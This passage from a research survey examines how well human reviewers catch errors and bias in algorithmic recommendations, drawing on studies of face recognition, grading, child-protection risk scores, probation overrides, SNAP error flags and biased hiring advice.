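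Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since written an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol in which they argue for separate roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

This kind of split works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The bone X-ray algorithm was 99.3 percent confident in one of its wrong diagnoses, and a hospital using this rule would have accepted that diagnosis without review. Radiologists might also work differently if they knew they would receive only the unclear cases. The calculation covers one condition at a time, but a single X-ray can show several, and the AI may be confident about some and not others.

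### When doctors know the patient

Computers have long helped to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the computer's false diagnoses of the condition. Some of the patients received drugs they did not need.

Once the diagnosis is certain, a simple guideline uses the patient's age and medical history to estimate the risk of a stroke and recommends blood thinners when it is high. Doctors often depart from this advice, and they may have good reasons, since blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2020), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues tested whether the departures reflected differences in how much patients would benefit. They used randomized trials to estimate which patients benefit most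 from the drugs, then compared these estimates with doctors' decisions in the US veterans' health system. Differences in expected benefit did not explain the departures, and following the guideline more closely would have prevented more strokes.

The trials can distinguish patients only by recorded characteristics, so the estimates may miss good reasons for withholding blood thinners, such as a patient's repeated falls or refusal to take them. But such cases would have to be common to justify the overall pattern.

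AI systems can now also gather much of the information that only the doctor used to have. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its system asked questions and ordered tests in very hard simulated cases and correctly diagnosed 83 percent of them, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had reference materials.

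## Do officials catch errors in public services?

Almost everyone can recognize a face, so agencies that use face recognition software often leave the final check of its matches to staff with no formal training in comparing photographs.

### Faces that an algorithm confuses

A face-recognition algorithm calculates how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the result exceeds a threshold that the agency chooses. With a high threshold, the algorithm rarely matches photographs of two different people but misses more genuine matches.

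In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the false matches that remain. They ran photographs of about 2,100 people through four commercial algorithms and selected pairs of different people that the algorithms scored as similar. Pairs in the loosest of three ranges would pass a threshold that lets through 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people, but not one that lets through 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the strictest range would pass at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in a million. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine such pairs and three pairs that showed the same person. An answer of "I am not sure" counted as rejecting the match.

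Volunteers caught 91.5 percent of the false matches in the loosest range and 79 percent in the strictest. Their sensitivity, d′, fell from 1.8 to 1.2. They also rejected 33 percent of the true matches.

Stricter thresholds leave harder errors because they remove the easy ones. Suppose an algorithm compares a million pairs of different people. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it wrongly matches 1,000 pairs, including many that a person could easily tell apart. Tightening the threshold to 1 in 100,000 removes the 990 least similar pairs and leaves the ten most similar. Reviewers with the volunteers' catch rates would miss about two of those ten, compared with about 90 of the original 1,000. Far fewer errors get through under the stricter threshold, but reviewers catch a smaller share of the ones the algorithm makes.

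People and algorithms judge similarity somewhat differently, so equally accurate algorithms can make errors that differ in how hard they are for people to catch. In the strictest range, the volunteers' d′ was 1.06 for one algorithm's errors and 1.44 for another's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider this when choosing an algorithm. But each algorithm supplied only three pairs per range, so one unusually misleading pair of faces could explain much of the difference, however many volunteers looked at it.

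With a catch rate of 79 percent and a wrongful override rate of 33 percent, reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce when about 29 percent of the declared matches are false. At a passport gate, nearly all travelers are the people in their passports, so a reviewer with these rates would mostly stop honest travelers. In a police search that compares a suspect's photograph with a million others at a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the algorithm would return about ten false matches and at most one true match. Review would remove about eight of the false matches, but two innocent people would remain on the list, and the reviewer would have a one-in-three chance of discarding the right person.

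The 33 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the researchers chose true matches that the algorithms had scored as relatively dissimilar. Trained examiners would probably do better too. But the photographs were clearer than most that agencies work with, and nobody told the volunteers that an algorithm had matched them. Reviewers who know about the algorithm's match may look less critically.

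### Grades and teaching videos

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people treat an error differently when they think an AI made it. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and others that an AI system had. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade, which was 8 for students with four right answers and 2 for students with one.

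A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the suggestion was too generous, the averages were 1.93 points for suggestions labeled as a colleague's and 1.81 for those labeled as an AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

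Teachers were more reluctant to correct a harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it. But the grade's supposed source mattered less than the averages might suggest, because teachers left about half of the harsh error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. They corrected even less of the generous error, whether they thought an AI or a colleague had made it.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers may take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. That explanation is tentative because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations, and gave these ratings only after choosing a grade. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), a summary for the public, emphasizes that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI grade. These group differences are also uncertain, and the researchers advise caution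 about them.

Every suggestion in this experiment was wrong, so it cannot show how often teachers would overturn a correct grade. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often reviewers rejected wrong scores and how often they rejected correct ones. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each aspect and said how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they analyzed 26 of these planted errors.

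The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. If every objection to a wrong score corrected it and every objection to a correct score made it wrong, review would correct as many errors as it introduced at an error rate of 0.10 / (0.44 + 0.10), or about 18.5 percent. About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were wrong, so the objections would have reduced errors. But of the 86 scores that the researchers had not altered, only 6 were more than one point from the reference score, an error rate of 7 percent. At that rate, the experts would catch about 31 errors in 1,000 scores and dispute 93 correct scores.

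They might catch even fewer, because they noticed only 29 percent of planted two-point errors, compared with 55 percent of four-point errors. The reference scores are also imperfect, because one researcher set them after reading the AI's comments.

The experts had already given their own scores, so those who noticed a bad AI score only had to leave theirs unchanged. After seeing a planted error, they revised 21 percent of their scores, and only about a sixth of those revisions moved toward the AI's score. Dong and colleagues therefore have little evidence that wrong AI scores misled experts who had already scored on their own. Experts who started from the AI's score might have followed it more.

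The face-recognition volunteers caught far more errors than these experts but were hardly better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Their d′, which measures this ability, was 1.2 in the strictest range, compared with about 1.1 for the experts. The volunteers caught more errors mainly because they were much more willing to reject outputs, so they also rejected three times as large a share of the correct ones.

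### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had an effect similar to planting errors in real reports of child abuse, which researchers could not ethically do. Workers on the county's hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's past contact with child-protection services and the courts. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

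For some time, the software wrongly read certain records as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing underestimates. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. For overestimates, the difference was clear only in the highest range of scores.

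The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the workers were right to worry about the underestimated cases. The county offered the family services after more than half of its investigations in that group, compared with 15 percent of its investigations of other cases in the same range. The county has these outcomes only for families it investigated, so the figures cannot show how many children in danger the workers missed.

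The workers could do this because they had the information that the software had misread. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records in the county's own system, where the entries were still correct. They also had experience reading such records from before the county introduced the score. A reviewer with these advantages can correct a score based on wrong data. Participants in most laboratory studies faced a kind of error that is harder to correct, in which the data are right but the prediction is bad.

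The workers may not have realized that any particular score was wrong. If they judged each case mainly from the call and the records, their decisions would still follow the correct score more closely than the displayed one. In support of this interpretation, workers investigated about 71 percent of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, and this share hardly changed with the displayed score.

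Yet workers had investigated only 58 percent of such cases before the county introduced the tool, so the tool seemed to influence them. It may have led them to study the records more closely, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to measure their effect well.

If we treat the recalculated label as the right answer, workers overrode about 43 percent of the wrong labels and 29 percent of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of only about 0.4 and a break-even error rate of about 40 percent. But these figures understate the workers' skill, because the recalculated score is itself a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the county never expected workers to follow the score every time. If a caller explained that a dangerous relative had moved out, for example, a worker who then decided against an investigation would count as wrongly overriding a correct label.

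### Risk levels in probation and parole

Probation and parole officers supervise people in the community after a conviction or a prison term. A risk tool assigns each person a level that determines how closely the officer supervises them, but officers can override that level. Researchers can then test whether the original or the adjusted level better predicts later arrests.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people under American federal supervision whose risk levels were set by a tool that officers could override. Officers did so in 10.6 percent of cases, almost always to raise the level. In pairs of overridden people where only one had a new arrest within two years, the tool had given that person the higher level 67 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The officers' adjusted levels did so 56 percent of the time, not much better than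 the 50 percent expected by chance.

Much of that drop came from a policy, not from judgments about individuals. The rules allowed officers to raise the risk level of people with sex-offense convictions regardless of their score, and officers put 93 percent of those they overrode for this reason at the highest level. When almost everyone in a group has the same level, the level cannot distinguish the riskier people from the safer ones. Discretionary overrides, which officers had to justify in writing, lowered the figure only from 67 to 63 percent. The following table shows new arrests among people with discretionary overrides.

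| Risk level | New arrests, grouped by the tool's level | New arrests, grouped by the officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% of 6,851 people | 9.7% of 175 |
| Low to moderate | 20.6% of 4,426 | 7.6% of 5,169 |
| Moderate | 29.3% of 1,919 | 18.1% of 3,731 |
| High | 18.8% of 32 | 21.7% of 4,153 |

Most people whom officers raised from low risk to the next level had few new arrests, as the tool had predicted. The officers' most common reason for raising the level was substance abuse, which the tool already counted. They may therefore have counted it twice, as the radiologists did with a single shadow.

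Canadian studies mostly find that overrides make predictions of reoffending worse. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that officers in Ontario overrode 15.4 percent of risk levels and raised 94.1 percent of those, and that the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well. Cohen and colleagues describe a smaller Canadian study in which most overrides lowered the risk level, and the overrides again made prediction worse. A study of 11,008 young people in Ohio found only a small decline in predictive accuracy, which could be due to chance.

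Officers may have had aims besides predicting arrests of any kind. An officer may supervise someone closely because a new offense would be terrible, even if it is unlikely. The Quebec study *Betting Against the Odds*, with data on 15,744 people, suggests that officers override when the predicted risk does not match how they think they need to manage the person. Officers also use some discretion that is not recorded as an override. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services. Many described informal ways to change a score, such as through how they interpret the facts they enter. One officer questioned the tool's rules on who counts as employed.

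An override to a higher level also brings closer supervision, which might prevent the offense the officer feared. A correct override would then look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate is 15 percent whether they group people by the original or the adjusted level. But both groupings contain the same people with the same arrests, so the overall rate would be identical however well supervision worked.

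*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern in Georgia. It covered 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a cutoff between two levels of supervision. Officers chose a stricter level than the tool recommended for 15 percent of them and a more lenient one for 11 percent. Within three years, 62 percent of the parolees whose officers followed the tool were arrested again, compared with 55 percent after a stricter override and 63 percent after a more lenient one. After various adjustments, stricter overrides were associated with reoffending rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, and lenient ones with no clear change.

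This may show that supervision works, but it is not evidence that officers predict better than the tool. If officers correctly pick out parolees with a 70 percent chance of a new arrest, and close supervision reduces that to 55 percent, the records will show a 55 percent arrest rate. The records would look the same if officers were bad at spotting risk and picked parolees who had only a 55 percent chance to begin with, and supervision did nothing.

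Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers choose riskier people for closer supervision, so its true benefit is probably even larger than their estimate. Their data make this uncertain. Parolees whose officers chose closer supervision than the tool recommended had more convictions for violence than those whose officers followed the tool, but they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drug and property offenses. Such people may worry an officer more yet be less likely to be arrested again for any offense. Adjusting for criminal history reduced the estimated benefit from 8.0 to 6.0 points, and unrecorded differences could account for some of the rest.

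The paper compares people whom officers moved to a different supervision level with people whom they did not, and officers did not make that choice at random. According to the paper, Georgia assigns parole officers at random, so researchers could instead compare everyone supervised by officers who often choose a stricter level with everyone supervised by officers who seldom do. That could be a better test, but it would measure the effect of stricter supervision, not the officers' skill at prediction. To measure that skill, researchers could ask officers for their preferred level and then assign the actual level by lottery.

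### An assumed correction rate for food benefits

Agencies often have to plan human review before they know how well it will work. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a new kind of check for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. In the simulation, an AI system flags caseworkers' mistakes, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub, for an experienced reviewer. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the benefits.

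The simulation assumes that 80 percent of the flags point to real errors and that reviewers correct 80 percent of those errors. It also assumes that without a flag, reviewers correct only half the errors in the part of the case they are checking. Under these assumptions, combining AI flags with risk scores would bring the error rate below 6 percent in 26 of 27 jurisdictions with high error rates. In the typical jurisdiction, using risk scores alone would cost about seven times as much as the combination.

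The simulation assumes that reviewers act on 80 percent of the AI's correct warnings about a caseworker's mistakes. Failing to act on a correct warning is a wrongful override, so the assumed f is 20 percent. The simulation also assumes that false flags waste time but never lead to a wrong change, so h is 100 percent. The 80 percent rate is not directly comparable to the 79 percent of false matches that the face-recognition volunteers caught, or to the 44 percent for the teaching-video experts, because those are rates of catching an AI's mistakes.

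| Output under review | Wrong outputs rejected (h) | Correct outputs rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Face matches, strictest range | 79% | 33% |
| Teaching-video scores | 44% | 10% |
| Mandatory labels on child-protection cases | 43% | about 29% |
| Food-benefit flags, as assumed | 100% | 20% |

The assumed f is within the measured range, but no group of reviewers in these studies came close to an h of 100 percent. Out of 1,000 flags, 800 would be real and 200 false. The simulated reviewers correct 640 errors and add none. If they rejected only 79 percent of the false flags, as the volunteers did with false matches, they would wrongly accept 42. At the video experts' rate, they would wrongly accept 112. Even if every false flag they accepted led to a wrong payment, reviewers would still remove far more errors than they added.

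The true number of added errors would probably be lower, because comparing a wage with a pay stub is easier than comparing two strangers' faces. Chohlas-Wood also tried a correction rate of 60 percent, and the combined approach still brought 24 of the 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. None of the alternative scenarios includes wrong payments caused by false flags, so a pilot would need to count the correct benefits that reviewers change as well as the errors they fix.

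## Do reviewers remove an algorithm's bias or add their own?

An algorithm can make a mistake about one person, such as misreading a pay stub or falsely matching a face. It can also be biased, meaning it treats comparable people differently because of a trait such as race, gender or nationality. The AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, so lawmakers expect reviewers to deal with bias too.

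Researchers can test whether reviewers remove an algorithm's bias or add their own by measuring how often equally qualified people from two groups get a favorable recommendation from the algorithm, and how often they get a favorable final decision. If the gap between the groups is smaller in the final decisions, reviewers have removed some of the bias. If it is about the same, they have passed the bias on. If it is larger, they have added bias of their own, most obviously when the algorithm treated both groups alike. One reviewer can do more than one of these at once, such as passing on a gender bias while adding one about nationality.

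A biased recommendation can still be accurate. If women repay loans slightly more often than men, a model that uses gender may predict repayment better, even where the law forbids using gender. A reviewer who removes the effect of gender could make the predictions less accurate and still be doing what lawmakers want.

### Why a bias is harder to notice than a mistake

Suppose an algorithm recommends interviews for 50 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of equally qualified Black applicants. A recruiter who reviews 20 applicants from each group will see about 10 recommendations for white applicants and 8 for Black applicants. Even a fair algorithm would produce a gap of two or more, in either direction, in most batches of this size, so the recruiter has little reason to be suspicious. An auditor with 1,000 applicants from each group would see about 500 recommendations for white applicants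 and 400 for Black applicants, and could rule out chance.

Even a recruiter who knew about the bias would not know which decisions to change. The algorithm rejected 12 of the 20 Black applicants, and a fair algorithm would still have rejected about 10 of those 12. Nothing in the files identifies the other two. If the recruiter approved two of the 12 at random, the two groups would have equal approval rates, but the recruiter would probably have missed both people the bias had harmed.

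Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people who had used a risk score on 25 defendants how fair it was. The score's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants in some batches of 25 than in others, but participants' fairness ratings were unrelated to this difference. They could hardly have noticed it in so few cases. The score gave false alarms for about 10 percent of the defendants who behaved well after release, or only about two people per batch.

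### Fair and discriminatory advice for 1,411 professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested what professionals do when they know an algorithm is biased. The experiment, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,411 participants in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking.

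The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. They measured how well the applicants would do as employees by having them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They measured how well the applicants would do as borrowers by lending them 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and letting them decide how much to give back. The researchers then trained models to predict the results of both tasks. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory models, which the researchers call "generic", also used gender and nationality. These models strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

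Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the participants, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model, and 477 saw grades from a discriminatory one. Both models graded each characteristic and the applicant overall. The researchers told the last group that the system took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This group therefore had to decide what to do about the bias but did not have to detect it.

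The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the fair and discriminatory systems equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

This weak influence still changed who benefited. Without AI, the professionals favored women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, their gender bias disappeared, but they still favored Germans, a bias the system did not have. With the discriminatory system, they favored men over women and again favored Germans over Italians. Human oversight is meant to correct a system's bias, but the professionals passed on the discriminatory system's bias against women, and the fair system removed some of their own bias.

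A small push can reverse a mild preference for women, so people who mostly ignored the advice could still go from favoring women to favoring men. If a system always recommends the man in a mixed pair and people follow it 55 percent of the time, men will be chosen in 55 of every 100 such pairs. An employer with thousands of applicants would see the difference in its records, but a recruiter who looked only at their own 12 choices would not.

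Before making their choices, participants said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Italians tended to prefer Italian applicants and Germans German ones. These preferences affected their choices as much with either system as without AI, so the professionals brought their own bias even to the fair system's advice. But the advice did not make that bias stronger, which is evidence against a worry in the theoretical literature that prejudiced people could use an unbiased grade as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely.

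The pay may explain why the warning had so little effect. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or paid back more money, and most would have earned more by following either system every time. In the researchers' own checks, the discriminatory models were about 91 percent accurate, compared with 85 percent for the fair ones, although the small sample and lack of separate test data may have inflated these figures. Anyone who overrode the discriminatory system to be fair could therefore expect to earn less. Many employers and banks create the same conflict when they reward staff for results.

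Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants are consistent with this result. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and said they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well. They also thought they were better than an AI system at judging a candidate's softer qualities, and doubted that it could grade an interview. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but telling professionals about discrimination will change little if they do not think it is their job to correct it.

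EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a public summary of the experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would at least show them a pattern they cannot see in individual cases.

### Racially biased hiring recommendations

People followed biased advice far more closely in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. The 528 participants were American adults recruited online, not professional recruiters. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. The researchers signaled race through names and memberships, such as a Black student association. All four were men with similarly strong resumes.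 The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could exclude rounds in which a participant was not paying attention.

Because participants had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more from one racial group than from the other. If these participants had no racial preference, white candidates should make up the majority of their picks about half the time.

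Participants first chose candidates without AI and then completed three rounds with simulated recommendations. In the neutral version, the AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. In the severely biased version, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate version on three real language models, which had favored white candidates about three-quarters of the time when ranking similar resumes. They also tested the reverse, with the AI favoring non-white candidates just as often. The jobs ranged from high-status, such as computer systems analyst, to low-status, such as housekeeper.

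The following table shows how often participants chose more white than non-white candidates, as estimated from 1,526 decisions.

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased toward white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely biased toward white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately biased toward non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
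| Severely biased toward non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The often-quoted finding that people follow biased AI 90 percent of the time therefore applies only to severe bias in high-status jobs. The result for moderate bias is more worrying, because moderate bias is closer to what real models show. Participants favored white candidates at a rate that did not differ significantly from the AI's, so they passed on almost all of its bias.

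Participants softened the severe bias a little, but not necessarily because they noticed it. If they had ignored the AI in a fifth of the rounds and picked without regard to race, their picks would have matched a severely biased AI's 90 percent of the time.

The experiment gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI. The candidates were about equally good, so following a recommendation did not mean choosing someone worse, and nobody had told the participants that the AI might be biased. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose between applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had their own preferences about these characteristics. This probably explains much of the difference between 90 and 55 percent. Recruiters choosing among clearly unequal candidates will probably follow biased advice less often than Wilson's participants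 did. But many real shortlists include near-ties, and in those cases recruiters could pass on the AI's bias almost unchanged.

Participants' own opinions of the AI offered little protection against its bias. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favor white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates than when they had no AI. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes (white candidates for high-status jobs, non-white candidates for low-status ones), but by 49 points when it went against them. They may have recognized only the kind of bias they had heard about. Wilson and colleagues found these patterns in an exploratory analysis, so other researchers need to confirm them.

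The researchers also tested whether a common exercise in workplace bias training, the implicit association test, would help. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and others afterward. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for instance, a racial group and high status are assigned the same key. People who took it first were about 13 percent more likely to favor Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs and about 13 percent less likely to favor Asian candidates for low-status ones.

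This is weak evidence that the test protects people from biased AI. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. There was also no evidence that the effect depended on which group the AI favored, so the test may have led people to choose against stereotypes in general. For high-status jobs, that would counteract an AI biased toward white candidates but add to the bias of one that favored Black candidates.

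Reviewers may be less likely to follow biased advice when they are aware of the specific bias. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) in which 260 people chose between candidates with German and Turkish backgrounds. They relied less on the AI's recommendations when they noticed the bias. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study also knew about the bias but followed the advice anyway, perhaps because they had money at stake.

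### Using the same advice differently

Reviewers can also create a gap between groups by accepting good advice more readily for some people than for others. For example, an algorithm might rate 20 percent of ethnic minority teachers and 20 percent of majority teachers as weak. If a school accepts 80 percent of these ratings for minority teachers and 60 percent for majority teachers, it will treat 16 percent of minority teachers as weak but only 12 percent of majority teachers, and it can defend each of these decisions by pointing to the algorithm.

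In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

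Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with civil servants, who make such decisions at work, and did not find that they followed advice selectively when it fit a stereotype. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Officials may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered more carefully than they would at work.

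*Disparate Interactions* found that people used a risk score unevenly when estimating the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Some of the 554 participants on Mechanical Turk were given the score and others were not. The score did not take race into account, but participants could see each defendant's race.

When the score was lower than the estimates people made without seeing it, it influenced participants equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, participants moved 68 percent of the way toward it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. For example, if people would estimate a 30 percent risk without the score and the score is 40 percent, participants would settle on about 37 percent for a Black defendant and 35 percent for a white one. Participants also gave a higher estimate than the score in 30 percent of cases with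 Black defendants and 22 percent of those with white defendants.

Race seems to have had only a limited effect here. Once Green and Chen accounted for other facts about the defendant, race no longer predicted whether participants went above or below the score, though it still predicted how much a higher score raised their estimates. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests and convictions, who were more often Black. The score already included those records, so participants were counting them twice, as federal probation officers may have done with substance abuse. This double counting can widen a racial gap even when the reviewer has no racial motive.

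The effect was also small. On average, a higher score raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference could be due to chance when the researchers compared averages for each defendant, but it was clearer when they counted every prediction separately. The score also reduced false alarms for both groups, moving participants about 39 percent of the way from their unaided rate to the algorithm's lower one. Participants who saw the score still gave false alarms for 18 percent of Black defendants who behaved well and 9 percent of white ones, but their uneven use of the score did not cause most of that gap. In Green and Chen's later experiment with simulated decisions, risk scores also widened the racial gap in detention only slightly.

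Professionals sometimes use advice evenly across groups. In the trial by Goh, Bunning and colleagues, GPT-4's advice improved physicians' answers by about as much when the patient was a Black woman as when the patient was a white man. In Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores before trial, an analysis cited in *Disparate Interactions* found no effect on racial disparities. Individual judges might still have used the scores unevenly, because differences between judges could cancel out in the overall figure.

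### When reviewers narrow a gap

In Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment, evaluators who had both detailed information about applicants and the algorithm's explanations narrowed the gender gap in lending decisions. They could do this without noticing any pattern in the algorithm's errors. For example, an algorithm might mark many women down for having little credit history. An evaluator who reads that one of them has run a family shop for ten years, with the loans in her husband's name, has good reason to judge her a better risk than the algorithm predicted and approve her. If the algorithm underestimates women more often than men, such corrections will help more women and reduce the gap.

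The participants in most of the bias experiments could not do this, because they had no private information. Wilson and colleagues had made the resumes equally strong, and Gaudeul and colleagues showed participants only the characteristics that the discriminatory models used. These experiments show that reviewers do not reliably remove a bias when they have only the facts the algorithm used. Reviewers with more facts may do better, provided that those facts are equally easy to obtain for both groups. For example, an evaluator who hears the family-shop story only when a woman's loan agent is talkative will miss other women with the same story.

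Reviewers can also reduce a disparity because they object to it on principle. Virginia's judges, who gave young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores suggested, could see each defendant's age and did not need statistics to know that the score counted youth against them. But discretion can also widen gaps. Judges in the mid-Atlantic bail court reacted to a violent case by becoming harsher, almost entirely toward non-white defendants.

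## Why do reviewers miss errors and reject correct outputs?

Bias accounts for only some of the mistakes in these studies. Reviewers also accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones when nobody's race or gender is involved. One reason is that checking takes effort, and the more accurate an algorithm is, the less often checking finds an error.

### The better the advice, the less it pays to check

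In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes this problem with a simple model. Let P be the probability, given the algorithm's advice, that a job candidate is good. A recruiter can follow the advice without checking it, or can study the application and always find the right answer. Studying costs C, measured as a share of the value of a right decision. It is therefore worthwhile only if

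C < P < 1 − C,

which means that the chance of the advice being wrong must be larger than C.

Suppose C is 12 percent and all applications look equally doubtful. If the algorithm is wrong 20 percent of the time, the recruiter studies every application and makes no errors. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, the recruiter studies none of them and lets every error through, so the better algorithm leads to worse decisions. The final decisions become almost perfect again only when the algorithm is almost perfect. The recruiter is behaving sensibly, because saving the effort matters more to them than avoiding the mistakes. But the employer bears most of the cost of a bad hire and might prefer that the recruiter kept checking.

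To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform. Each decided which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a math test in an international survey, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or more than 99 percent of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practiced on 12 applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The following table covers the other 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

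| AI's accuracy | Recruiter followed the AI | Recruiter was right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters whose AI was 75 percent accurate spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those whose AI was 85 percent accurate. Their decisions were right slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, their advantage was borderline statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people work harder when they know their AI is less accurate, but weak evidence that a less accurate AI leads to better decisions.

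"Falling asleep" also exaggerates what happened. Recruiters with the AI that was 85 percent accurate spent about as long on each application as those without AI, and they overruled a quarter of its recommendations. They were right 74 percent of the time, but would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

If the AIs were as accurate on these applications as the recruiters had been told, the averages imply that recruiters with the better AI caught about 52 percent of its errors and wrongly overrode 22 percent of its correct recommendations. Recruiters with the weaker AI caught 95 percent and wrongly overrode 31 percent. The 95 percent figure is hard to believe, since recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time unaided. Still, recruiters with the weaker AI seem to have been better at telling wrong advice from right, not just more willing to reject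 it. The extra time may have helped, or the weaker AI's errors may have been easier to spot.

Most of the benefit of the weaker AI came from experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think for themselves. The same habit made them gain less from the almost perfect AI, which raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

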